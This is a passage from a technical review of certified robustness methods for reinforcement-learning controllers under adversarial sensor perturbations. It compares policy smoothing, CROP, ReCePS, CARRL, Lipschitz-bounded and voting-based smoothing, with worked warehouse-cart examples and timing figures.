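Before deployment, the designer runs the policy with this noise for thousands of complete runs and records the returns. A theorem then converts the distribution of returns into a lower bound on the policy's return under attack. An attack may still change individual actions, but a certificate for the whole run can allow for some mistakes mattering less than others. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters less when the ball is far from the paddle.

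The global method in *CROP*, called GRE, uses the same kind of controller. One of its certificates gives a lower bound on a chosen percentile of the attacked returns, such as the median. If an attacker can change each of H observations by up to ε, the p-th percentile under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, so Φ(0) = 0.5. The √H appears because the combined size of H changes is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ε√H when each change has size ε.

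Suppose the cart starts 128 cm from the pallet, brakes on readings below 55 cm and adds noise with σ = 3 cm. If it brakes at 48 cm as intended, it has made nine decisions. Without an attacker, it has three likely outcomes:

| Outcome | Return | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 48 cm | 8 | 83.3% |
| Brakes one step early, at 58 cm | 7 | 15.9% |
| Continues at 48 cm and crashes | −91 | 0.8% |

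Suppose an attacker can shift each reading by up to 1 cm. Then ε√H/σ = 1 × 3/3 = 1. For the median, p is 50%, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 and p′ is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. In the runs without an attack, the lowest 0.8% of returns are −91 and the next 15.9% are 7, so the 15.9th percentile is 7. The attacker therefore can't lower the median return below 7.

In practice, the designer has a sample of runs rather than the exact percentages. With 10,000 runs, the 15.9th percentile is roughly the 1,587th lowest return. To allow for sampling error at 95% confidence, the designer uses the return about 60 places lower, which is still 7.

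GRE can also bound the mean return, but this bound assumes that the return could change as quickly as its full range allows. The cart's range is 99 points, and the bound subtracts 79 points from a mean of about 7, leaving −72. Wu and colleagues consider this bound too loose for practical use.

A median of 7 reveals little about crashes, which could happen in almost half of the runs without lowering it. The same mathematics can bound the crash rate directly. An honest rate of 0.8% could rise to at most

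Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.008) + 1) ≈ 8%

Without the noise, a cart that brakes below 55 cm never crashes when an attacker shifts the reading by up to 5 cm. Adding the noise makes it crash in 0.8% of runs even if nobody attacks. Smoothing makes more sense for a large network that is harder to analyse than the cart's threshold.

Most of the computation for the guarantee happens before deployment. On a desktop graphics card, Kumar and colleagues needed between 0.12 and 4.65 seconds to play one run, depending on the task and the noise level. The 10,000 runs behind a certificate, played one after another, would therefore take between 20 minutes and 13 hours. Most GRE experiments, with 10,000 runs of 500 steps each, finished within three hours. The extra work at run time is generating and adding one noise value for each input number. A camera image of 84 × 84 pixels needs 7,056 such values, but the network still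 runs only once.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, including Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. On these two tasks, the certified average return under any permitted attack was higher than an undefended policy's average return under an actual attack. Their attack on the smoothed policy did much less damage than the certificate allowed. They couldn't tell whether the certificate was too pessimistic or the attack too weak.

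### Attackers who adapt during the run

GRE's proof assumes a fixed sequence of noise and attacks, and Wu and colleagues say it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts during the run. This gap is important because real attackers can often watch the controller. If the cart brakes on a reading that should have made it continue, an observer can infer that the noise was probably negative and use that to choose the next attack.

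The usual smoothing proof works when an attacker fixes all the changes in advance, because the unaltered and attacked readings then follow normal distributions with the same shape and different centres. If the second change depends on the first noise sample, the combined distribution can have a different shape, and the standard formula no longer applies.

Kumar and colleagues close this gap with an argument in four steps:

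1. They show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. For any random strategy, there is a strategy without randomness that does at least as much damage.
2. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to find the worst case. Among all outcomes with the same honest probability, it identifies the one whose probability an attack reduces most.
3. They start from the last attacked step and work backwards. Once everything before a step is fixed, the remaining attack is an ordinary shift of a normal distribution. Its direction makes no difference to the worst-case bound, only its size, so they can move the remaining attack budget to the earlier step. They repeat this until the whole budget lies in one number of the first observation.
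4. The problem now involves a single normal distribution, shifted by the full budget B. If an outcome has probability at least p without an attack, its probability under attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The budget B is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole run, so an attacker can spread it out or save it for one critical moment. If the cart completes 95% of its runs safely and B equals σ, it completes at least 74% safely under attack. If B is twice σ, the guarantee falls to 36%.

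The first-step attack was constructed for the proof, and real attackers may do better by waiting. In the cart example, shifting all nine readings by 1 cm uses a budget of 3 cm and raises the crash rate to about 2%. Shifting only the reading at 48 cm by the full 3 cm raises it to 7.7%, close to the 8% limit.

When B = ε√H, the policy smoothing formula matches GRE's percentile formula, and both apply to the same kind of noisy policy. GRE's percentile bound therefore also holds against adaptive attackers, although the proof comes from Kumar and colleagues rather than *CROP*.

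### Long runs and short control periods

Policy smoothing worked for one round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, but gave no useful certificate for a full game, played to 21 goals. Kumar and colleagues explain that their worst case allows any disturbance to affect all future rewards. In Pong, though, each round is almost separate from the last, so the policy usually concedes only one goal per mistake. The attack budget needed to disrupt every round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the policy can't tolerate a matching increase in noise.

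The same square root means that fast controllers need a lot of noise. At 500 Hz, the control network of the *MonoRace* drone makes 30,000 decisions a minute. If an attacker can alter every reading by ε, the total budget B for a minute is about 173ε. To keep B/σ at 1, the controller would have to add noise with a standard deviation σ of about 173ε. The tokamak's control period is 0.1 ms, so it makes 10,000 decisions in one second, and the factor for that second is 100.

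Policy smoothing is thus fast enough for short control periods, but its guarantee is poorly suited to them. The designer could certify shorter stretches of a run, but would have to account for the attacker's influence on the starting state of each new stretch.

### Getting more from the same runs

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) instead use the recorded runs to search for the lowest possible mean return across every distribution of runs within a certain distance of the distribution without an attack, including those an attacker could produce. The distance is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Using an f-divergence turns the search into a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns, which standard software can solve quickly.

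The method uses 1,000 runs to choose the two unknowns and 10,000 fresh runs to calculate the bound at 99% confidence. Fresh runs are necessary because the first set may happen to favour the chosen values. Mu and colleagues report that the calculation takes 0.016 seconds per attack budget on Cartpole, compared with 0.039 seconds for policy smoothing. Both times are negligible compared with the time needed to play the runs, and neither affects the deployed controller.

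*ReCePS* claims higher lower bounds, especially on Freeway and for large attack budgets. This is surprising because Kumar and colleagues prove that their formula can't be improved without further assumptions about the task. Their proof uses a one-step game that reaches the formula's bound exactly. If the return in such a game falls steadily as the first reading rises, the bound is exact for every return threshold at once, and therefore for the mean too.

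The improvement may come from handling sampling error better. With 10,000 runs and 99% confidence, the standard allowance for error in a whole distribution is 1.6 percentage points. For an attack budget of B = 2σ, the policy smoothing formula turns that allowance alone into 45 points. A method that works with the average directly could avoid some of this loss. This would be consistent with the larger gains at large budgets, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

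*ReCePS* also covers attacks that policy smoothing doesn't. One version limits the sum of the absolute changes to the observations. Another limits how many actions an attacker can replace, which matters if the attacker can reach the link between the controller and the motors. In the second version, the policy itself picks a worse action at random with a set probability. Mu and colleagues found that raising this probability made the Cartpole policy more robust to such attacks, but a deliberately poor action could be unacceptable in a plant or vehicle.

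### Searching every run an attacker could cause

LoRe, another method from *CROP*, gives a lower bound on the return of every attacked run that begins from a given state, apart from a small chance of sampling error. It requires a simulator in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and works as follows:

1. At the starting state, it smooths the Q-values as LoAct does and computes the attack size needed to make each alternative action win.
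2. It follows every action that an attacker of the current size could cause, and repeats the calculation at each new state. This produces a tree of possible runs.
3. When the tree is complete, its lowest return is the certified bound.
4. It then increases the attack size to the next value at which another action becomes possible, and extends the tree.

LoRe can abandon a branch early if rewards are never negative and the branch's total reward is already at least as high as the lowest total from a complete run. Even so, the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible runs. At 2 seconds per smoothed state, processing the final states alone would take 24 days.

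The searches took from a few hours to four or five days. They covered 200 steps in the Atari games, but only 10 in Cartpole and a motorway driving simulator, where the policy earns rewards much more often. Wu and colleagues say that LoRe is unsuitable for long runs or large sets of actions. When it finished, its bounds were often tight, and in many cases an actual attack reduced the return exactly to the certified value.

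LoRe only partly settles the guarantee in advance. Its search happens before deployment, but the certificate applies to the smoothed policy, so the controller still has to average over a batch of noisy copies at every step.

### Proving that the whole loop is safe

Closed-loop verification covers the repeated interaction between the policy and the system it controls. One method calculates a reachable set for each step, meaning all the states the system could be in after that step. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

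For example, suppose the cart with the 55 cm threshold, which is safe against a 5 cm attack, starts anywhere from 90 to 100 cm away. After four steps, its distance is between 50 and 60 cm. The attacker can make it continue from many of these distances, which brings it to between 40 and 50 cm. It then brakes, except that at exactly 50 cm the attacker can still produce a reading of 55 cm and make it continue to 40 cm. At 40 cm, no permitted change can prevent it from braking. None of these sets of possible distances includes one below 40 cm, so all of the starting distances are safe.

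When a neural network chooses the actions, the verifier must calculate which actions it could choose for each set of observations. The verifier usually calculates a slightly larger set than the true one, because exact sets soon become too complicated. This excess carries over to each later step and can grow until the calculated set includes unsafe states that the system could never reach. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the error but requires more computation.

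The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used a table of over 2 GB to choose turning instructions, and researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network has five inputs, five possible instructions and 300 ReLUs in six layers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked properties of these networks, such as the requirement that a distant aircraft not trigger a turn, and some proofs took many hours. In recent editions of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, the best tools have settled almost all the ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each.

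Most of these questions concern a single decision, however, so answering them correctly doesn't prove that aircraft avoid each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop and found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. Their result is a warning about single-decision proofs, but it also supports verification before deployment, because they found the collisions without putting an aircraft at risk.

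A Lyapunov function can be used to prove stability without following the system step by step. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every action makes the number smaller, the system approaches the target.

Suppose a machine's distance *x* from its target grows by 20% per step if left alone, and the policy corrects it by 0.7 times the measured distance:

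x′ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x

The function V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the machine approaches its target. If an attacker can change the measurement by up to ε, the machine's next distance from the target is at most 0.5|x| + 0.7ε. This is smaller than |x| whenever |x| exceeds 1.4ε. An attacker who changes the measurement by up to 1 cm can therefore keep the machine off target, but only by about 1.4 cm in the long run.

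For a neural controller, a second network often represents the Lyapunov function. A program searches for states where the function does not decrease, and training corrects these failures. A verifier then checks the whole region. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. Their test systems included a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs over larger regions and much faster verification than an older general-purpose solver. These systems are still far simpler than a policy that receives thousands of pixels.

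The methods in this approach leave different amounts of work for the controller:

| Method | Work before deployment | Extra work per decision | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP, RADIAL-RL, WocaR-RL | Modified training | None | Nothing without a further proof |
| Policy smoothing | 10,000 runs in the experiments | One noise sample | Mean return, or the chance of reaching a given return |
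| CROP-GRE | 10,000 runs in the experiments | One noise sample | Mean return or a chosen percentile |
| *ReCePS*, observation attacks | 11,000 runs and a short optimisation | One noise sample | Mean return |
| CROP-LoRe | Tree search, hours to days | A full batch of noisy copies | Lowest return from one starting state |
| Reachable sets, Lyapunov functions | Proof for the policy and a model of the system | None | Safety or stability within the model |

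### When the assumptions are wrong

A proof made before deployment depends on a model of the system, and small errors in that model can invalidate the proof. If the cart sometimes moves 11 cm per step instead of 10, it can continue from 50 cm and end up 39 cm from the pallet, too close to stop. In the Lyapunov example, the proof fails if the distance grows by 80% per step rather than 20%, because the policy's correction is then too weak.

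Supporters can build such errors into the proof. If the cart's step can range from 9 to 11 cm, raising the braking threshold to 56 cm restores the guarantee. The Lyapunov proof can cover growth of up to 50%, although an attacker could then keep the machine about 3.5ε off target instead of 1.4ε. This approach works when engineers know the range of errors, but the extra margin makes the controller more cautious.

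Kumar and colleagues' theorem needs no explicit model. It makes no assumption about how the environment works, and even allows it to have a hidden memory. But the recorded runs must come from the same conditions as the later ones, so a certificate based on simulator runs applies only to the simulator. Few teams could collect 10,000 runs on a real tokamak. The EXL-50U analysis mentioned earlier covered only 251 discharges.

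A simulator can also be too predictable. Kumar and colleagues added random repetition of actions to the Atari games because a policy could otherwise memorise a winning sequence and ignore its observations. No observation attack would affect such a policy in the simulator, but the policy would be useless in an environment that behaved differently.

Fewer real runs can still support a guarantee. If 59 independent runs all succeed, the true success rate is at least 95% with 95% confidence. The smoothing formula then guarantees a success rate of at least 74% under an attack with B = σ. If 299 runs all succeed, these lower bounds rise to 99% and 91%. These numbers are reasonable for a warehouse cart, but the runs must include the same noise, and any later change to the policy or the machine requires new runs. A proof likewise applies only to the exact network the engineers checked, so compressing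 the network afterwards can invalidate the proof.

The assumed attack size matters just as much. With smoothing, the same recorded runs provide a bound for every attack size, so the designer can see how quickly the guarantee weakens as attacks grow. A reachable-set proof for a 5 cm attack does not show this unless the designer repeats it for other sizes. None of these calculations covers an attacker who works outside the assumed limits, for instance by changing the network's weights.

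A subtler problem is that a guarantee may not hold for every starting state. LoRe covers one starting state, and policy smoothing covers an average over the starting states in the recorded runs. If one run in a thousand begins on a wet floor, the certified average could remain high even if the cart crashes in every such run. Closed-loop proofs can cover every state in a region, but someone has to ensure that the system starts inside it.

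Supporters can reply that checking a few assumptions takes much less computation than certifying an action. A controller can compare the cart's latest movement with the permitted range in a few operations, although an attacker who controls the distance sensor can falsify the result of this check too. The controller would therefore need an independent measurement, such as wheel speed, and a safe response when the two measurements are inconsistent.

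## The case for certifying each decision as it is made

A proof made before deployment covers the states and conditions that engineers anticipated. At run time, the controller has one observation and needs one action. Supporters of run-time certification argue that only a check made at that moment applies to the system's actual state. An attacker may have altered the observation, but if the assumed attack limit ε is right, the true state lies within ε of the observation. Checking that small region takes far less computation than checking every state the system might reach. The designer can also change ε without retraining, for example when a sensor deteriorates.

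If the certified radius exceeds the attack limit at every step, the policy always chooses the action it would have chosen from the true reading, so the whole run goes exactly as it would have with no attacker. This is a much stronger guarantee than a lower bound on the median return.

But the checks can't all succeed, because the certified radius shrinks to zero wherever the policy switches from one action to another. For the warehouse cart, with its 50 cm threshold and a 5 cm attack, readings between 45 and 55 cm get no certificate. The cart moves 10 cm per step, so every approach to the pallet includes at least one reading in that band. The choice matters most there, and the controller has to act without a certificate.

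### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that certificates for image classifiers stop short of this problem. They flag an answer as sensitive and leave it unchanged. The group's own method, CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), changes how the controller chooses. For each action, it calculates a lower bound on the network's Q-value across all the true states that could lie behind the observation *o*. It then takes the action with the highest lower bound:

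action = argmax over a of Q_low(o, a), where Q_low(o, a) ≤ Q(o′, a) for every o′ within ε of o

With the cart's exact Q-values, continuing is worth −99 at any distance below 50 cm. If the attack limit is 5 cm, the worst case for continuing is therefore −99 at any reading below 55 cm, while braking is worth 0. CARRL brakes below 55 cm, the same threshold the designer earlier had to set by hand to make the cart safe. If the attack limit grows to 6 cm, the threshold automatically moves to 56 cm.

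Finding the exact worst case of a neural network is as hard as exact verification, so CARRL settles for a bound that is quick to compute. It adapts Fast-Lin, a bound-propagation method designed for image classifiers:

1. Each number in the observation becomes a range, from its measured value minus ε to its measured value plus ε. The limit can differ from one input to the next, and is zero for inputs that the attacker can't touch.
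2. At each ReLU, the algorithm computes the lowest value *l* and the highest value *u* that could arrive. If both are positive, the ReLU is on. If both are negative, it is off. Otherwise it is undecided.
3. The algorithm replaces each undecided ReLU with two parallel straight lines, one below its output and one above:

 u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

4. With only straight lines left, the whole network reduces to one linear function per action, which never exceeds the network's real output within the range.
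5. The lowest value of a linear function over a box of inputs needs no search. It is the function's value at the observation minus the sum of ε_i·|A_i|, where A_i is the slope for input *i*.

### Two actions worked out by hand

The cart's small network from earlier can serve as an example. Let its score be the estimated value of continuing at distance *d*, and let braking be worth 0:

Q(d, continue) = ReLU(d − 40) − ReLU(d − 60) − 10

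At a reading of 52 cm, no ReLU is undecided, so the value of continuing is d − 50, as before, and the bound is exact. The ordinary policy uses the reading itself, gets 2, and continues. CARRL uses the worst case, a true distance of 47 cm, gets −3, and brakes.

At 62 cm, the range is 57 to 67 cm, and the ReLU at 60 cm receives anything from −3 to 7. It is undecided, and its lines have a slope of 7/10. The formula subtracts this ReLU, so a lower bound on the total needs the upper line:

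(d − 40) − 0.7(d − 57) − 10 = 0.3d − 10.1

The lowest value is 7.0, at 57 cm, so CARRL continues. In this case the bound equals the true minimum. Adding up the separate ranges would have given a looser lower bound of 17 − 7 − 10 = 0, the same value as braking, because the ReLU at 40 cm outputs at least 17 and the one at 60 cm at most 7. Those two outputs can't occur together, since the cart would have to be 57 cm and 67 cm away at once. The straight lines avoid this error because they remain functions of the same *d*.

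The bound is sometimes looser. At 42 cm, the ReLU at 40 cm is undecided, and its lower line falls to −2.1 although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This makes the bound −12.1, while the true minimum is −10. The error doesn't matter here because braking is chosen with either value, but in a larger network such errors carry through to later layers, and they grow with ε.

CARRL also produces a certificate. With an upper bound Q_up calculated in the same way, the most that the chosen action can lose, compared with the best action for the true state, is

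max over a of Q_up(o, a) − Q_low(o, chosen action)

At 52 cm, continuing is worth at most 7 points and braking is worth 0, so braking loses at most 7. Unlike a certified radius, this guarantee lets the attack change the action but limits the resulting loss.

Those points are the network's own estimates, though. This network estimates the value of continuing from 49 cm at −1, when the real return is −99. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the correct Q-values and acknowledge that in practice it won't. If every estimate were within some error α of the truth, the designer could widen the certificate by 2α. The chosen action would stay the same, because the correction lowers every action's bound equally. But α is usually unknown. The Q-values also depend on the assumption that later decisions will be good, and Everett and colleagues leave the problem of attackers who plan several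 steps ahead to future work.

### What the bounds cost in time

Everett and colleagues timed CARRL on one desktop processor:

| Task | Hidden layers | Actions | Network alone | Network with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2 layers of 4 neurons | 2 | 0.24 ± 0.03 ms | 0.68 ± 0.06 ms |
| Avoiding a pedestrian | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 11 | 0.30 ± 0.04 ms | 1.85 ± 1.62 ms |

Calculating the bounds therefore takes about as much computation as running the network two to five more times, compared with 10,000 times in *CROP*. An earlier version was much slower because it ran the network separately for each of the 11 headings in the pedestrian task. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) report that it took about 20 ms per decision. One run took about 2 ms with bounds and 1 ms without. The later program calculates the bounds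 for all the actions in parallel.

These are averages, and the spread in the pedestrian task is nearly as large as the average. In the earlier 10 ms budget, sensing and actuation leave 4.5 ms in the worst case. If the ± 1.62 ms is a standard deviation, as many as 27% of decisions could take 4.5 ms or longer without contradicting the reported figures. The true share may be tiny, but that can't be established from a mean and a spread. The variation probably comes from the software or the processor, because the algorithm needs roughly the same multiplications for every observation. CARRL runs no search that could suddenly take a thousand times longer, so an engineer could derive a worst-case execution time for it on suitable hardware.

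Large inputs are a bigger obstacle. Everett and colleagues expect CARRL to run in real time on larger problems, because Fast-Lin's run time grows in proportion to network size and faster graphics-card versions exist. But they also say Fast-Lin takes up to 200 ms per image for a network that reads handwritten digits, and Lütjens and colleagues say it takes tens of seconds for networks that classify small colour photographs. Both are too slow for a camera-based policy that must act every 10 ms.

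In the group's own test on images, in Pong, the attacker may only move the ball down, by up to a set number of pixels. Instead of using bound propagation, CARRL creates an image with the ball at each height it could have come from, runs the network on all these images in parallel, and picks the action with the best worst case. A limit of 7 pixels requires only eight images. The result is exact for this attack but doesn't cover an attacker who changes other pixels.

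Any spare time could be spent on tighter bounds. Everett and colleagues computed these in the pedestrian task using linear programming, which solves the same simplified problem more thoroughly. For ε below 0.1, the quick and tighter bounds led to the same action more than 99% of the time, though they disagreed more often as ε grew. The quick bounds therefore seem good enough for small attacks, at least with a network of this size.

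### When caution stops the robot

In the pedestrian task, a simulated robot moves at 1 m/s and chooses a heading. It gets 1 point for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The attacker falsifies the pedestrian's position. CARRL reduced collisions under both deliberate attacks and random noise. The reward rose as ε increased to about 0.1 m, then dropped sharply above roughly 0.2 m. In a demonstration with ε at 2 m, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even though the readings were accurate.

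The straight-line bounds loosen, which causes part of the problem. In one example with a large ε, the lowest value the researchers found for an action was 0.3, but CARRL's bound was 0.16. The robot's detours also take it into situations that were rare in training, where the Q-values are unreliable. Even perfect Q-values and exact bounds wouldn't remove the problem entirely. If the pedestrian could be almost anywhere, every route to the goal might end in a collision, which scores −0.25, while running away scores 0.

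The designer therefore has to estimate the attacker's strength quite well. In Cartpole, an attack of size 0.075 reduced the average reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to the maximum of 200. Much larger values of ε made the reward fall steeply again. If ε is smaller than the real attack, the robot moves more freely but the certificate no longer holds.

Sensor noise has no firm limit. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the sensor's standard deviation, which covers about 95% of normally distributed errors. At 100 decisions a second, around five readings a second would fall outside that range.

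### Reading the radius from a single run

CARRL recalculates its bounds for every observation because an ordinary network can be much more sensitive in some places than in others. A designer can instead build a network with a limit on its sensitivity everywhere. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the most that an output can change per unit of change in the input. If every action's score has the constant *L* and the best action leads by *g*, an attack of size δ can reduce the lead by at most 2Lδ. The certified radius is therefore at least

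r = g / 2L

To certify a decision, the controller runs the network once, subtracts one score from another and divides the result. The certificate is absolute, and computing it has almost exactly the same worst-case time as running the network alone.

An ordinary network also has a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound on it. But this bound is often far too high to be useful. If each of three layers can triple a change, the bound is 27, even if no real input makes all three do so at once. Lipschitz-bounded policies avoid this problem by restricting the layers during training. Suppose the attacker can change each input number by up to a fixed amount. Sorting a list of numbers can't increase the largest change in the list, and neither can a weighted sum if the sizes of its weights total at most 1. A network built only from such layers has a constant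 of at most 1, however many layers it has. SortRL builds its policy from layers of this kind.

For the cart, the restriction does not weaken the certificate. If the score for continuing is d − 50 and the score for braking is 50 − d, each changes by 1 per centimetre. At 80 cm, continuing scores 60 more than braking, and the formula gives a radius of 30 cm, which is the exact distance to the threshold.

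The restriction lowers reward when good control depends on small differences in the observation. If two observations need different actions and lie less than 2*r* apart, any policy must either take a worse action or give up the certificate of radius *r* for at least one of them.

A tight limit can do more harm when the action is a continuous quantity. In the earlier Lyapunov example, a machine's distance from its target grew by 20% per step unless the policy corrected it. Suppose the policy corrects by *k* times the measured distance, so that *k* is its Lipschitz constant. For *k* between 0.2 and 1.2, an attacker who shifts each measurement by up to ε can keep the machine off target by

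kε / (k − 0.2)

With k = 0.7, this is 1.4ε. With k = 0.3, each action is less than half as sensitive to the attack, but the value rises to 3ε, so a less sensitive policy is not always more secure. At k = 0.2 or below, the policy can't bring the machine back even with unaltered readings.

### Votes instead of averages

Randomized smoothing can be seen as a way to give any network a Lipschitz limit without restricting its layers. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) proves that smoothing limits the change in a score between 0 and 1 to about 0.8/σ per unit of change in the observation. However, smoothing can require many noisy copies of the observation. *CROP* averages Q-values, and the cart's crash penalty widens their range so much that a reading of 65 cm needed about 16,000 copies.

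S-DQN, Sun and colleagues' method for discrete actions, uses votes instead. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value, and the controller takes the action with the most votes. Vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, so the range of the Q-values no longer matters. In experiments, Sun and colleagues certified each action with 100 copies at α = 0.05.

On the cart, with noise of σ = 5 cm, the policy brakes on a noisy copy of a 65 cm reading only if the noise takes it below 50 cm, which happens 0.13% of the time. In most batches of 100 copies, the policy therefore chooses the same action for every copy. With the same Hoeffding margin as *CROP*, such a batch certifies a radius of 5.8 cm, which covers the 5 cm attack.

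LoAct clips Q-values to the recorded range, so its certificate remains valid for the clipped policy even if the real range is wider. Sun and colleagues also argue that *CROP* can overstate its radius in that case, which would be true if the algorithm used the raw values.

The drawback of voting is that it ignores how bad a mistake would be. At a reading of 55 cm, 84% of the copies vote to continue, so the controller continues, whereas *CROP*'s average with the full crash penalty favours braking. The voting controller in effect uses a 50 cm threshold again, and only the certificate shows which decisions are risky.

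Votes also permit a sharper calculation than Hoeffding's. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the usual procedure for image classifiers, in which a few copies select the answer and a fresh batch tests it with an exact binomial limit. If all *m* copies in the fresh batch agree, the radius is

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/m))

Suppose one copy selects "continue" and 17 fresh copies agree. The certified radius is then 4.9 cm, and raising σ to 5.1 cm brings it just above 5 cm. The 18 runs take 0.25 ms each, which uses all of the 4.5 ms left in the worst-case budget. At 100 decisions a second, the controller would need 54 fresh copies per decision to be 99% confident that all the certificates it issues in one second are correct. Running them in sequence would take about 14 ms per decision.

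This is much better than *CROP*'s 10,000 copies suggest, but the cart has only one input. In an image, the radius limits the combined change to all the pixels. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway, where 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.116. Their strongest test attack changes each pixel by up to 0.05. If it changes every pixel in an 84 × 84 image by that much, the combined change is 4.2, about 36 times the largest possible radius. S-DQN's per-action certificates therefore don't cover this attack, and its performance under the attack is an experimental result, not a guarantee.

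### What smoothing does to the reward

Noise can greatly reduce the reward of a policy trained without it. Sun and colleagues averaged rewards over three Atari games, Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, on a scale where an undefended policy with no attacker scores 1. A policy trained with RADIAL-RL scored 0.926 without an attack. Adding smoothing noise after training reduced this to 0.310, still without an attack.

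S-DQN puts a denoising network in front of the policy. The denoiser is trained to reconstruct the clean image and to lead the policy to accurate Q-values. S-DQN combined with RADIAL-RL scored 0.929 without an attack and 0.735 under the strongest attack of its type, compared with 0.210 for RADIAL-RL alone. But every noisy copy has to pass through both networks. The policy alone takes 0.25 ms per copy, so running 100 copies in sequence takes 25 ms before counting the denoiser.

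The same experiments show that a test can easily make a smoothed policy look more robust than it is. A standard attack, which computes its changes as if there were no noise, lowered the basic S-DQN policy's score in Freeway only from 34 to 32. When Sun and colleagues included the noise in the attack's calculations, the score fell to 6.6. In RoadRunner it fell from about 47,000 to zero. Each result is an average of only five games, but the differences are large.

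For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the group developed S-PPO. It takes the median output over the noisy copies and certifies a range for it instead of a radius, because almost any change in the observation moves the steering slightly. If the attack is half as large as σ, the attacked median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs for the observation. With 100 copies and an allowance for sampling error, this range widens to roughly the 21st and 79th percentiles. If the outputs at those percentiles are 2° to the left and 3° to the right, the attacker can't push the steering beyond them. The certificate doesn't establish that the vehicle is safe at both angles.

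Sun and colleagues tested S-PPO on two simulated walking robots. The best version of S-PPO kept a normalised reward of 0.604 under the most damaging of four attacks, compared with 0.266 for the same training method without smoothing. They also used 1,000 recorded runs to calculate a lower bound on the reward of a whole run. That bound applies to a controller that adds one noise sample per decision, while the certificates for single actions apply to one that combines many samples, so a designer can't claim both guarantees for the same controller.

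### Stopping when the answer is clear

Drawing a fixed number of copies wastes time on easy decisions. With adaptive sampling, the controller draws copies only until the votes show whether the decision can be certified. At a cart reading of 80 cm, the votes agree almost at once. At 51 cm, the true radius is only 1 cm, so the controller can soon rule out a certificate against a 5 cm attack. Readings near 55 cm take the longest because the true radius there is almost exactly 5 cm.

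Repeated checking can invalidate an ordinary confidence limit, because the controller gets many chances to stop when the samples happen to look favorable. A confidence sequence avoids this problem because its limits hold at every sample size simultaneously. Input-specific sampling instead chooses a sample size for each input, so the controller uses fewer copies where more would add little.

Lin and colleagues compared input-specific sampling and a confidence-sequence method with standard smoothing on image classifiers, using a data-centre graphics card and up to 100,000 copies of each image. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, standard smoothing took 9.8 s per image, input-specific sampling 6.6 s and the confidence-sequence method 1.2 s. The three methods certified similar shares of images at a radius of 0.5 (41.4%, 39.3% and 40.9%, respectively). On larger photographs, the confidence-sequence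 method reduced the time per image from 123.5 s to 24.9 s.

These savings are also averages. A decision near the limit can use every copy allowed, and an attacker can choose false readings that produce such decisions. To meet a hard deadline, the engineer has to allow time for the maximum number of copies, so adaptive sampling saves energy or frees the processor for other work but doesn't permit a shorter control period.

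### Replacing the noisy runs with a formula

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), Lin and colleagues' own method, runs the network once instead of repeatedly and calculates how quickly its internal features change with the input. It then treats the network as linear near that input, so normally distributed noise in the input becomes roughly normally distributed noise in the output scores. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The algorithm draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes much less computation than running the network 100,000 times, and calculates a radius from them in the usual way.

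On small devices, the savings are dramatic:

| Device | Network | Standard smoothing | LBS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494× |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267× |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33× |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28× |

All three networks classify images, and even 0.9 s is 90 control periods of 10 ms. A small policy network would be faster. The speed-up also depends on comparing LBS with 100,000 copies, while S-DQN uses only 100. At the Raspberry Pi's rate of about 7 ms per SqueezeNet run, 100 copies would take 0.7 s, half as long as LBS.

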